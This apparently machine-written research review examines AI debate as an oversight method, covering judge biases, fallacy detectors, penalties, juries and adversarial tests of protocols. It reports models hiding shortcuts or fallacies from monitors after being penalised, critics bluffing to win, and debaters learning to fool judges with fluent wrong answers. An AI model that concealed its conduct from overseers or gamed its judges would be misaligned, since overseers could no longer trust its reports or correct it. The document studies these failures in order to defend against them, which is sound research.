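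The candidates rebutted 59 percent of the attacks and answered 32 percent with a counterattack. Models that simply acted as debaters rebutted 67 percent and counterattacked in 15 percent. When told to play the particular candidate, the models rebutted 76 percent and counterattacked in 17 percent. The models differed widely. Gemini 3.0 Pro counterattacked in about a quarter of cases, while GPT-4.1 mini almost never did.

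Gajewska and colleagues treat the models' restraint as a shortcoming, because voters reasonably care about a candidate's character. Their account of such debates shows why a counterattack is tempting. An argument is acceptable only if it survives criticism *and* its speaker is credible:

Accept(A) = LogicalStatus(A) × Ethos(X)

Here A is an argument by speaker X, and each factor is either 0 or 1. A successful attack on X's credibility therefore defeats all of X's arguments, even if nobody has answered any of them.

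This restraint is welcome in a debate between two copies of one model, because an attack on one copy's reliability applies equally to the other. But designers can't count on it. Gajewska and colleagues suggest that the restraint comes from safety training, though they did not test that explanation, and none of their models was trained to win these exchanges. When Google DeepMind trained proposers to answer a critic, the proposers learned to make accusations of their own.

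### Penalties and concealment

Rulings and flags can also affect training if the protocol takes points from a debater whenever a detector finds a fallacy. There is a strong case for this when the detector is reliable, because otherwise a debater keeps using any trick that wins, and the judge has to resist it every time. Penalties make the trick rare, so the judge can concentrate on the question.

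The size of the penalty depends on the detector's error rates. At the rates used earlier, the detector flags 80 percent of bad-faith turns and 10 percent of innocent ones. If a bad-faith turn raises the chance of winning by five percentage points, a penalty of about 0.07 points per flag cancels the gain. An honest debater who takes ten turns then loses 0.07 points on average through false flags. Two honest debaters lose equally if the detector flags them at the same rate, but it may flag critics more often, because a critic has to attack more than a proposer and some detectors will mistake attacks for fallacies.

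A debater in training may learn to hide fallacies from the detector rather than avoid them. Suppose it still makes 50 bad-faith moves in 1,000 turns but disguises them so well that the detector catches only 20 percent. The number of flags falls from 135 to 105, and only 10 of those 105 are correct. A designer who tracks the number of flags will think debaters have become fairer, although their conduct is as bad as before. To cancel the same gain, the penalty would now have to be 0.5 points per flag, and an honest debater would lose an average of half a point over ten turns.

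Google gave a real example of concealment in its October 2026 report *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to what a model wrote in its reasoning. The model openly discussed 61 percent fewer shortcuts, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google cites this as a reason not to penalize what models write in their reasoning.

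The comparison with debate holds only partly. A model's written reasoning can show overseers what the model is doing, so penalizing that reasoning can hide the conduct without changing it. In debate, the public statements are themselves the conduct, so a penalty that stops a debater from misquoting its opponent helps the judge even if the debater would still like to misquote.

The danger is greater when a debater can replace a visible breach with a subtler one that does the same harm. A debater that loses points for ignoring questions may start giving long, vague replies that the detector does not flag. Penalties are therefore safest for breaches that someone can establish from the record, such as a false quotation or a definition that contradicts an earlier one. A flag for vagueness or a skewed paraphrase should lead to a question to the debater or a note to the judge, not an automatic loss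 of points. The designer should not penalize apparent insincerity, because the detector's result would be a guess and the debater would learn to sound sincere.

The designer should also keep some means of detection out of training. They can use one detector only to measure conduct, not to set rewards, and have people read a random sample of turns, including unflagged ones. If the training detector flags fewer turns while the readers find as many bad-faith moves as before, the debaters are hiding their tactics. For the same reason, the designer should not penalize the debaters' private reasoning, where a plan to mislead the judge may appear before it appears in the debate.

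## Preparing the judge: what human and model judges miss

Detectors and penalties won't remove every trick from a debate, so the judge has to reach a verdict with some still in the transcript. Two studies from October 2026 seem to conflict on how well people manage this. In one, rhetorical tricks moved people's verdicts toward whichever side used them. In the other, reading a debate corrected many people's mistakes.

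### Detective stories with one slanted side

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) at Brown University had language models debate who was guilty in four short detective stories, in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. One debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had found most suspicious. Both debaters had the full story, but the judge read only the debate. Each debater spoke three times, to set out facts, make its accusation and rebut the other's.

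A model then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal to exploit one of four weaknesses in human judgment:

- **Anchoring**, the tendency to stick to information that comes early. The rewrite changed where the debater brought back facts the judge had already read.
- **Overlooking fallacies.** The rewrite drew on seven fallacies, including the straw man and the false dilemma.
- **Jargon.** The debater used technical or legal wording that added nothing to the argument.
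- **Length.** The debater spoke for longer and gave an additional supporting reason.

Each story had one plain debate and sixteen rewritten ones, because each manipulation appeared on either side in two versions, for a total of 68 debates. The analysis covered 369 people recruited online. Each person read one debate and named the culprit, with a 50-cent bonus for a right answer.

The manipulations moved verdicts toward the side that had them by 8.6 percentage points on average (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Judges chose the first speaker 67 percent of the time when that speaker had the manipulation and 50 percent of the time when the opponent did. The 8.6 points are about half of that difference because they measure the shift from the midpoint between the two cases.

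The estimates for single manipulations ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. None was statistically significant alone, because each was based on a fraction of the judges. The differences between them could easily be due to chance, so a designer can't tell from this study which trick to guard against first. The figure for length is also hard to interpret, because a careful judge might be right to give some weight to an additional reason.

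The debates were also a biased sample of rhetoric. Before recruiting people, Liu and colleagues had six language models judge every debate. They kept a rewritten debate only if at least one model moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new version. The 8.6-point effect therefore comes from tricks that had already worked on at least one model. Debate training would also select for tricks that work, but over thousands of debates and against the judge it actually uses, so the effect could be larger.

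After giving their verdicts, only 30 percent of the judges who had read a manipulated debate could say which side was slanted, and 11 percent could name the manipulation. The judges who identified the slanted side had chosen it 48 percent of the time, and the others had chosen it 63 percent of the time. An unaffected judge would have chosen it about half the time, because the manipulations helped the true and false sides equally often. This suggests that noticing a trick protects the judge, although judges who had already rejected a side may have been readier to call it slanted.

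### Ordinary debates about unfamiliar science

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro's team asked human judges about ten little-known scientific and technical developments. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. Judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

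Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it. Under consultancy, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance, but the judges became more confident.

The study's 507 human judgments come from five experiments, only one of which tested a single judge on the claim under debate. Its percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. The group started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so an unlucky start may explain some of the improvement. Guessing would also produce 53 or more right answers out of 92 about 9 percent of the time. The result is decent evidence that debate can correct people's mistakes, but their accuracy after the debate was still far below the OpenAI team's 90 percent target.

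Judges who were confident after the debate were somewhat more often right. When Carro's team pooled the judges from two experiments, 61 percent were right overall, compared with 74 percent of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. In a one-off check, a designer could withhold verdicts that the judge is unsure about. Relying on confidence is riskier in training, because a debater could learn to make judges confident. The consultants did this without making judges more accurate.

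### Why both results can hold

Carro's team compared the same judges before and after an ordinary debate, so their study can't show whether the benefit of debate survives deliberate tricks. Liu and colleagues compared judges who read differently slanted debates. Because they never asked those judges for an answer beforehand, we can't tell whether debate helped them.

Suppose that a plain debate raises accuracy from 41 to 58 percent and that a trick moves verdicts by 8.6 points. If the debater defending the false answer uses the trick, accuracy falls to about 49 percent, so the debate still helps, but only about half as much.

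The formats also differed in ways that probably matter. Carro's debaters wrote simultaneously, and the researchers showed their arguments in both orders. The 100-word limit left little room to win by length. The subject matter differed too. Someone who knows nothing about supersonic aircraft can learn a decisive fact from a debate, while the judge of a detective story has to weigh clues that both sides interpret.

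Earlier experiments found a similar pattern. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer questions about long texts. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge, and in 2024 Khan and colleagues reported gains for model judges in similar conditions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) also hid the text and found that training the debaters to win made the judge more accurate. Kenton and colleagues found smaller gains over consultancy in mathematics, coding and logic in 2024.

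Debate may thus help mainly by supplying facts the judge lacks. But oversight is often difficult because the judge may have the whole solution and still be unable to tell whether it is right.

### Model judges that check and model judges that repeat

Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of model judges in the experiments by Carro's team. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. The small model Gemma 3 fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, a drop that could not be due to chance. The stronger models probably knew many of the facts from their training, so they had little to learn from a debate. All of these judges are weaker than the best models of late 2026.

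Elasky and colleagues showed judges the whole problem and the proposed solution, and found that debate helped when the critic outperformed the judge and the judge checked the critic's claims. They assessed the checking by reading the judges' reasoning. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges who reached correct verdicts had nearly always worked through the problem themselves. In the pairing of two gpt-oss models, the judge worked through the problem in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one, because it tended to summarize the critic's objection instead.

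Where debate helped, it did so mainly by making judges accept fewer wrong solutions. The rate of such errors fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the rate of rejecting correct solutions stayed roughly flat. This is valuable in training, because accepting a wrong solution rewards the reasoning that produced it.

In June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added mathematics problems and, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, compared verdicts on problems where the critic was right with those where it was wrong. In a pairing where debate helped, the judge's recall fell from 0.88 when the critic was right to 0.47 when it was wrong. Some of the fall must come from the problems, since critics err on harder ones. Still, the researchers think the judge was often just accepting what the critic said without checking it. The high rates of checking don't contradict this, because they cover only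 the verdicts that turned out correct.

Whether debate appears to help also depends on the baseline. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge had a macro F1 of 0.75 with debate and 0.68 when the proposer argued for its solution unopposed. But it also scored 0.75 when it read the solution with no argument, so the critic here only undid the harm from one-sided advocacy.

One reader objected that macro F1 could favor debate merely because debate judges divide their verdicts more evenly. The researchers replied that plain accuracy also rose, by about 11 points in both logic pairings and 7.6 in the stronger coding pairing. The same reader called the set-up a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. This objection is harder to answer, because the critic was free to agree with the proposer, so a judge was often right to trust it. A critic that earns points for every rejection deserves less trust,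 as the bluffing critics trained at Google DeepMind showed.

This difference may also explain a disagreement about rebuttals, since a reply has more to correct when the critic is trying to win. Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit, while Kenton and colleagues found that a proposer's reply helped a weak judge during training.

A designer can turn these findings into an audit before using a model judge:

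1. Collect problems with known answers that resemble the ones the judge will face.
2. Have the judge and the critic separately assess the same solutions. Go on only if the critic is clearly better.
3. Read a sample of the judge's reasoning in debates, including its wrong verdicts, to see whether it works through the critic's objections.
4. Look separately at the cases where the critic was wrong. If the judge follows the critic there too, it is adding no protection.

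Elasky and colleagues recommend an audit based on the two conditions, and the last step follows from their later figures. The audit still needs to be validated on new pairings of models.

### Rotating the speaking order

Liu and colleagues found that judges were right 63 percent of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41 percent when it spoke second. Measured the same way as the manipulations, that is a shift of 11 points, about as large as the estimate for length. However, each story had only one speaking order, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories. The culprit may have been easier to identify in one pair, and four stories are too few to rule that out.

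The advantage can also go to the second speaker, whom model judges usually favored in the 2025 experiments on AI debaters' beliefs. A designer therefore can't correct for order by giving one side a fixed handicap.

Debate researchers already deal with this by having both sides write at the same time and swapping the order in which the judge reads their arguments. Swapping makes an experiment fair on average, but each verdict still depends partly on which side came first. With the Brown figures, judges who saw the two orders equally often would be right about 52 percent of the time.

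In training, randomizing which side the judge reads first may be enough, because the advantage of order then favors neither side over many debates. A one-off check needs judgments in both orders. A model judge can read the debate both ways without remembering the first reading, and the designer can withhold the verdict if the two results differ. People remember what they have read, so the designer has to give each order to a different group.

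In some debates, the two sides can't take turns going first, because the critic has to read the proposer's solution before attacking it. Giving the proposer a short reply at least stops the critic from always having the last word.

### Asking for evidence on each disputed claim

A judge who asks for evidence has less reason to rely on whoever sounds more expert. In the Brown study, 242 judges explained their verdicts. Of those who focused on physical evidence, 77 percent were right, compared with 46 percent of those who wrote about other things, such as motive or opportunity. Liu and colleagues call this only an association. The physical evidence may simply have happened to point to the culprit in these stories.

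Looking for evidence can also make judges more confident in a wrong answer. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants read GPT-4's answer and researched the question online. Half also received questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. The guidance gave no overall advantage, and both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

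No opponent took part in that experiment, so it didn't test debate. A smaller experiment by the same researchers came closer to doing so. People who discussed difficult questions with GPT-3.5 answered 69 percent correctly, and people who also read its arguments for both answers got 73 percent right. The model alone got 75 percent right, so participants would have done at least as well by accepting its answers.

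These results suggest that the judge shouldn't search alone. For each disputed claim, the protocol can have the judge ask the debater who made it for the exact passage or calculation that supports it, then ask the opponent what that evidence leaves out. In the bus-lane debate, A would quote the fall in off-peak journey times and B would reply with the all-day average. A researcher working alone has little reason to look for contrary evidence, but the opponent looks for it because finding it helps them win.

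Many debate experiments have let debaters quote from a source, but requiring them to give evidence for every disputed claim has only been proposed. That requirement also depends on a source that neither debater controls. If the judge can consult only what the debaters provide, asking for evidence just produces more argument.

### A checklist from the rules of argument

The legal scholars Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich documented in 2007 how courtroom judges also rely on quick impressions, and recommended checklists and explicit lists of factors to slow them down. According to Liu and colleagues, such measures have made different judges' rulings more alike. More consistent rulings aren't necessarily more accurate, since a checklist can lead every judge to the same mistake.

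The ten rules for a critical discussion can supply the questions. Before choosing a winner, a debate judge could write a short answer to each of these:

1. What exactly does each side's answer claim, and have both sides kept to that meaning?
2. Which unanswered challenge would change the verdict?
3. Does each important criticism attack something the opponent actually said?
4. What supports the disputed claim once I leave out repetition, technical wording and remarks about the opponent?
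5. Which agreed facts does my verdict depend on, and could both debaters be wrong about one of them?
6. Am I accepting an answer only because its opponent argued badly?

In the bus-lane debate, the second question would have brought the judge back to whether A's "yes" covered the whole day, and the fourth would have led the judge to disregard A's remark about B's misreading.

The questions need to be this specific because a judge who asks only whether a case is well argued can miss the tricks that matter. Liu and colleagues had a language model score all 68 debates with a rubric from competitive debating, and required both sides of each debate to pass. The debates with planted fallacies passed along with the others.

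No rule covers anchoring, because a debater may return to a favorable fact at any point without evading, distorting or obscuring anything. The fault is in how the judge weighs the fact. Argumentation theory describes what debaters owe each other, but correcting the judge's own weighting takes methods from psychology, such as separate ratings for each claim. The forum essay *Can we trust the judge?* proposes a version of this in which judges rate every subclaim and their own confidence before choosing a winner, while a third AI system flags possible bias.

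No evidence from debate supports either that proposal or a checklist based on the ten rules. A trial would be cheap because Liu and colleagues have released their debates. Researchers could give the checklist to half of a new group of judges and see whether the 8.6-point shift shrinks. They would also have to check accuracy, since a checklist that makes judges suspicious of every flaw would count against a true answer that is argued clumsily. The result would apply only to debaters who hadn't trained against the checklist, since those who had might learn to satisfy its questions superficially.

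### Combining several judges

A jury that decides by majority vote can be more accurate than a single judge. If each judge is right 60 percent of the time and they err independently, a jury of three is right 65 percent of the time and a jury of seven 71 percent. But if each judge is wrong more often than right, adding judges makes the jury less accurate. If a trick lowers each judge's accuracy to 40 percent and their errors are still independent, a jury of three is right 35 percent of the time and a jury of seven 29 percent.

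Voudouris, Witte and Akata apply this concern to recursive debate in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). As Carro's team describe the argument, systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win, and a diverse jury might reduce that risk. The important measure is how judges do on the worst claim a debater can steer toward. If a judge is right about 95 claims in every 100, a debater who can choose the topic of the next round will look for one of the other five. A second judge with different weaknesses may get that claim right, but a copy of the first judge will not. Adding more judges doesn't help if they all share the same error, because the majority vote will still be wrong.

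*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK AI Security Institute, also treats such errors as a weak point of debate. It includes how to train judges and when to consult a person in the protocol's design, which is a good reason to decide the jury's composition before the debates begin.

Carro's team tested juries by recombining the verdicts of their human judges. With majority voting, the juries were right 43.1 percent of the time before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. With votes weighted by each judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, the highest human accuracy under any protocol.

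The advantage over a single judge is smaller than these gains suggest. Individual judges in the pooled data were right about 61 percent of the time after the debate, so majority voting added one or two points and weighting by confidence added about four. Both voting methods improved by about 19 points, so the weighted groups finished higher because they started higher. Weighted voting looks promising, but this test of it in debate was a reanalysis of small groups. Debaters could also learn in training to raise the confidence of the judges they mislead.

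Discussion with other judges did not clearly improve people's accuracy. Their accuracy was 63.0 percent after the debate and 62.2 percent after the discussion. People who deliberated with two language models improved from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, which could easily be chance.

Discussion can make model judges less accurate. Carro's team put three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel, gave them different starting beliefs through their instructions, and required a consensus. Accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent during the discussion. Judges in the minority changed their answer 54 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for judges in the majority. Accuracy fell even on panels where most judges had started with the correct belief, from 92.6 to 81.9 percent.

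Panels that mixed different models did better. With seven judges, discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent, but it slightly lowered the accuracy of seven copies of one model. The study also gave each judge on the mixed panels a different personal background, so the benefit may not come from the models alone. It didn't test voting on a mixed panel, the design that the theoretical argument most clearly supports. Panels of seven were not reliably better than panels of three.

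Until someone runs that test, the safest design is a small panel of judges with different backgrounds or from different model families, who vote before they see one another's opinions. Half the judges should read the debate in one order and half in the other. If they use the same checklist, the designer should compare their errors on problems with known answers, because shared questions may make them overlook the same things.

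The standard theory of juries assumes that judges err independently, so each additional vote to convict makes guilt more likely. *When consensus acquits* examines what follows when someone can capture the judges, using the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaism, as its example. The Sanhedrin could acquit by a bare majority but needed a majority of two to convict. A debate protocol could similarly let a bare majority reject an answer but require a larger one to accept an answer that would be dangerous if false. Unanimous votes should still be reviewed when the judges are copies of one model, because a single trick could have persuaded them all.

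## Testing a protocol against debaters that try to obstruct it

Almost nobody has tested checklists, stakes on accusations, or juries against a debater that is trying to defeat them. A protocol that works when both sides cooperate may fail when one side looks for gaps in it, so a test needs a debater that looks for them. The test also needs questions with known answers so that the testers can tell when obstruction has succeeded.

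### Run, break, repair

The OpenAI team that ran the physics debates in 2019 worked in a cycle. The version below is adapted from Barnes and colleagues:

1. Choose questions that the testers can answer and that attentive judges often get wrong.
2. Set a target before the first debate, as the OpenAI team did when it asked for more than 90 percent correct verdicts.
3. Let one side obstruct. It defends a wrong answer by any means the rules allow.
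4. When the judge picks the wrong answer, find the move that caused the mistake and describe it precisely enough for someone else to repeat it.
5. Change one rule to stop that move, and check that the change doesn't create an obvious new problem.
6. Run the debates again. If they reach the target, make the test harder with more debates, harder questions, outside attackers or a bounty for breaking the protocol.

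Testers can add to the team's method by changing only one rule at a time. If they change two together and the debates improve, they can't tell which change helped or whether one did harm.

Preparing the dishonest case also tests whether the question is well specified. Barnes and colleagues did not realize that several promising questions were underspecified until they tried to argue for the wrong answers and found reasonable cases for them. Debates on such questions should not count as failures of the protocol, because the fault is in the question. The team looked for questions that were "the easiest thing that should work but doesn't", since the cause of a failure is easier to find when the question is easy.

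Testers should also let the obstructing side make every choice the rules leave open, which is why the OpenAI team let the dishonest debater pick the objection for the next round. If the honest side still wins, it should also win when someone else chooses. If it loses, the testers can replay the debate with the honest side choosing, to see whether the choice caused the loss.

Judges in the OpenAI test had the advantage of knowing that exactly one debater was honest. Barnes and colleagues defend this on the grounds that if honesty beats every dishonest strategy under that assumption, honesty is still the best strategy. They had not worked out how the assumption would affect training, where both debaters may obstruct. Testers should therefore include some debates in which both sides defend wrong answers, and count how often the judge declines to endorse either.

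### Debaters told to obstruct

The simplest way to get an obstructive debater is to ask a debater to obstruct the protocol. People are good at this because they can study the rules, invent a way around them and explain afterwards what they did. But skilled people are scarce and can take part in only a limited number of debates.

Language models can take part in thousands of debates. A tester can check the protocol against each obstructive tactic separately by telling one model to evade questions, another to flood the judge with claims and a third to make false accusations.

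Models may not be very good at obstructing on request, though. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues warn that all such tests assume current models can imitate misaligned behavior reasonably well. When Kenton and colleagues told critics to mislead the judge, the critics were at first vague and pedantic, often missed blatant errors and sometimes accepted plainly faulty mathematics. A protocol's success against such a clumsy debater is weak evidence that it works, but a failure is important because a skilled debater could defeat the protocol too.

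### Picking the best of many attempts

A tester can get a stronger opponent without any training by having a model make many attempts at a move and keeping the one that most impresses the judge. Researchers call this best-of-n selection. Suppose a pool contains N attempts, ranked from 1 for the worst to N for the best. If the tester draws n of them at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the best, the probability of keeping the attempt with rank r is

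(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

In a pool of 50 attempts, the top one has a 2 percent chance of being selected with one draw, 18 percent with ten and 33 percent with twenty. The tester can therefore increase the pressure on the judge gradually by drawing more attempts from the same pool.

In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment applied this method to both sides of a debate. It chose 28 problems that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved at most 60 percent of the time, covering programming, visual puzzles and computer-checked proofs. For each problem, Sonnet wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which took about 52,500 calls and cost about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged how likely each solution was to be correct.

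On the programming problems, selecting solutions only for the judge's approval made the proposer win more often, but with less accurate solutions. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On the proofs, however, the rebuttal lowered accuracy, and giving the proposer more room to think worked better than debate.

Selecting the most damaging critiques made no detectable difference to the proposer's accuracy, compared with using unselected ones. This could mean a critic needs no special skill, but the experiment is too small to establish this. Stronger selection also relies on fewer attempts from the pool, which makes the estimates noisier. On five of the ten programming problems, selection helped because the selected critics were better at finding an input on which the program failed. On another problem it did harm, because even the best critics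 couldn't find such an input.

One of the group's examples shows why testers should check the critiques as well as the verdicts. A program had to calculate the average number of random steps a walker needs to visit every point of a network. For three points in a row, starting in the middle, the program's formula gives 6. The correct value is 5, because the walker takes one step to reach an end and then an average of four to reach the other. The judge was 59 percent sure that the program was right after a critique with no counterexample. Its confidence fell to zero with another critique, which used the three-point case but incorrectly gave the value as 4. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample, although the judge reached the right verdict through a wrong calculation.

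Selection can only find tricks that the model already tries. If a trick appears in one attempt out of 1,000, a pool of 50 attempts has about a 5 percent chance of containing it. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that selection also starts over on each question, so it can't reinforce a trick that works on all of them. To save money, the group gave its debaters no private reasoning, so critics raised several false objections before they reached a real one. This could make the judge distrust the real one too.

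### Training to win

Training the debaters is the most demanding of the three tests because it can make a rare trick common. It is also the closest to how developers would use debate.

Kenton and colleagues compare their training experiment with a concurrent one by Wells and colleagues, who trained a model with 30 billion parameters to act as both proposer and critic on competition mathematics. The critic learned to condemn solutions harshly whether or not they were wrong. When it spoke last, it sometimes accepted a solution at first and then attacked it in its final turn. The judge, a much smaller model, rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the proposer's solutions kept improving. A correct solution was probably still somewhat more likely to win than an incorrect one, which would be enough to guide training.

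Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in that experiment could already solve most of the problems before training, and think this is why Wells and colleagues artificially limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). Kenton and colleagues used harder problems in their own experiment, and debate kept the judge reliable for much longer. Together, the two results suggest that a protocol's success on one set of problems is weak evidence of how it will do on another, even within mathematics.

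How long a training test must run depends on how fast judge hacking develops. That pace may depend on the gap in ability between the judge and the model in training, or on the judge's ability alone. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) compared these explanations by training two small models on school mathematics against various judges, in 12 pairings and 42 training runs. The models had no opponent, so the study covers only how a lone proposer exploits a judge.

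Wang measured how many of the wrong answers that a judge would originally have rejected it came to accept. If a judge accepts 20 percent of wrong answers at the start and 60 percent later, training has fooled it on half of the remaining 80 percent:

(0.60 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.50

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less at the end (rank correlation −0.69, 95 percent interval −0.94 to −0.14). The gap in ability was a weaker predictor of how much judges were fooled at the end (−0.30, with an interval that includes zero).

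The study didn't establish what determines how quickly judges are fooled. In one planned comparison, the judge with the larger lead over its model was 30 percent fooled after about 17 training steps, while the judge with the smaller lead took about 45. This result counts against the gap explanation, but 12 pairings are too few to rule it out. Only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, and it solved the problems about as well as that model did. The study therefore provides little evidence about judges clearly weaker than the debaters, which is the situation debate is meant for.

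A judge's size is a poor guide to how well it resists being fooled. The same small model ended up fooling three judges from different model families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 37, 67 and 85 percent of the time. Testers should therefore use the judge they plan to use in practice. The answers that fooled these judges were mostly fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes, such as adding 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

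Testers also need to know when the debaters have stopped improving, because a protocol that works against a half-trained opponent may fail against a fully trained one. The win rate can stay steady while both sides improve, so Kenton and colleagues had each debater play slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. Later critics stopped doing consistently better than earlier ones about a quarter of the way through training, and later proposers did at about 40 percent.

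### What to measure

A single score can hide most of what an obstructive debater does. In Wang's experiment, one judge's approval rate rose from 57 to 91 percent while the model's accuracy fell from 33 to 25 percent. In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, the proposer's accuracy rose while the judge became less reliable. A test should therefore record several measures:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Problem it can expose |
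|---|---|---|
| Verdict accuracy | Correct verdicts as a share of all verdicts | The protocol misses its target |
| Honest wins | Wins for the honest side as a share of debates with exactly one honest side, separately for each role | Honesty pays for proposers but not for critics |
| Wrong answers accepted | Accepted wrong answers as a share of all wrong answers | Proposers fool the judge |
| Right answers rejected | Rejected right answers as a share of all right answers | Critics fool the judge |
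| Each type of bad-faith move | Turns that contain the move as a share of all turns | A new rule suppresses one trick and encourages another |
| Honest debaters penalized | Penalized turns as a share of all turns by honest debaters | The rules punish mistakes or fair criticism |

Suppose a test includes 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Under the old rules, the judge accepts 90 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. After a rule change that helps critics, the judge accepts 78 right answers and 8 wrong ones. Verdict accuracy is 85 percent both times, but the judge now accepts fewer than half as many wrong answers and rejects more than twice as many right ones. The change may be worthwhile in a one-off check on a dangerous action, but it is less attractive if honest proposers lose so often that training no longer rewards honesty.

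People who count bad-faith moves should not know which side was honest or who won, because otherwise they may find more faults in the loser. They also need to separate bad-faith moves from mistakes. For example, a penalty for B's misread figure in the bus-lane debate belongs in the last row of the table.

Verdict accuracy is also misleading if debaters can choose which answer to defend. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a judge who believes whatever a model argues. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose its answer to school mathematics problems, it picked the right one more than 90 percent of the time. A judge who always believed it would therefore score above 90 percent without providing any oversight.

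To avoid this, they propose measuring how much better a debater does by arguing for the truth:

agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after a debater has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after a debater has argued for it. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. For the credulous judge, both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero. When identical debaters argue both sides at once, the measure is equivalent to scoring the judge's accuracy, so it is most useful for comparing debate with methods that have only one speaker.

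The measure can also show whether honesty becomes more or less of an advantage as debaters become more persuasive. In a small experiment with 100 questions, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that the truth had a larger advantage when debaters were more persuasive. They caution that the trend might not continue with debaters far more capable than people.

### Sixty debates without a failure

Suppose a protocol gets through 60 debates against an obstructive debater and the judge is right every time. If the true failure rate were 5 percent, the probability of 60 correct verdicts in a row would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 percent. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence, solve

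(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 0.049. The testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 5 percent. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of debates.

Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate below 1 percent takes 299 debates without a failure, and lowering it below 0.1 percent takes 2,995. A single failure among the 60 debates raises the limit from 4.9 to about 7.7 percent. The testers would then need 93 debates in total, with no other failures, to bring it back below 5 percent.

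The calculation assumes that the debates are independent. Ten debates on each of six questions don't count as 60 independent tests, because some questions are harder than others. In the extreme case, where the question alone decides the outcome, the testers have only six independent results, and the failure rate could be as high as 39 percent. Using 60 different questions is safer. The questions should also be new, because a rule that testers wrote to fix failures on the old questions will probably do well on the old questions.

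The limit also applies only to the tactics in the test. If the 60 debates include ten each of evasion, flooding, nitpicking, false accusation, shifting definitions and misleading selection, the limit for each tactic is about 26 percent. The result provides no limit for a tactic nobody tried. Training makes this worse because it pushes debaters toward tactics the test missed.

Even rare failures matter when a developer runs debate on a large scale. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would probably not show up in 60 debates, but it would produce about 1,000 wrong verdicts in a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate such risks from smaller tests. They estimate the probability that each request to a model produces a harmful response. The highest probability they find grows predictably as they try more requests, so they can forecast the risk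 for up to a thousand times as many. They studied behavior such as helping with dangerous chemistry, not debate. A tester could try the same approach by estimating how often an obstructive debater fools the judge on each question. The forecast would still assume that the debater's strategy stays the same.

### Questions without checkable answers

Arcadia Alignment, Wells and colleagues, Wang, and Kenton and colleagues all tested their methods on mathematics, programming or puzzles, because known answers let them count the judge's errors. But debate is most useful for questions without known answers, such as whether a research report is misleading about its results.

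In mathematics, a judge who doubts both debaters can often substitute a number into an equation or work through a small case, but a judge of the research report may have only the debaters' opposing accounts of which results matter. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be much harder to tell from sound ones in such cases. Even in programming, automatic tests cover only part of what people want. Kenton and colleagues note that a program can pass every test and still be difficult to maintain.

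In one respect, mathematics may be the harder test. The judges used to train Google DeepMind's debaters had to rule on the final answer, which can be correct even when the reasoning is flawed. A judge who accepted that a step was wrong therefore still had to work out the answer, whereas someone reviewing a report for flaws could stop once a debater had demonstrated a serious one. Results from mathematics could be too pessimistic for some questions and too optimistic for others. Elasky and colleagues rightly decline to treat their results on code and logic as evidence about less exact subjects.

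In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate improved people's accuracy but had mixed effects on model judges, so a protocol's results with model judges may not predict its results with people.

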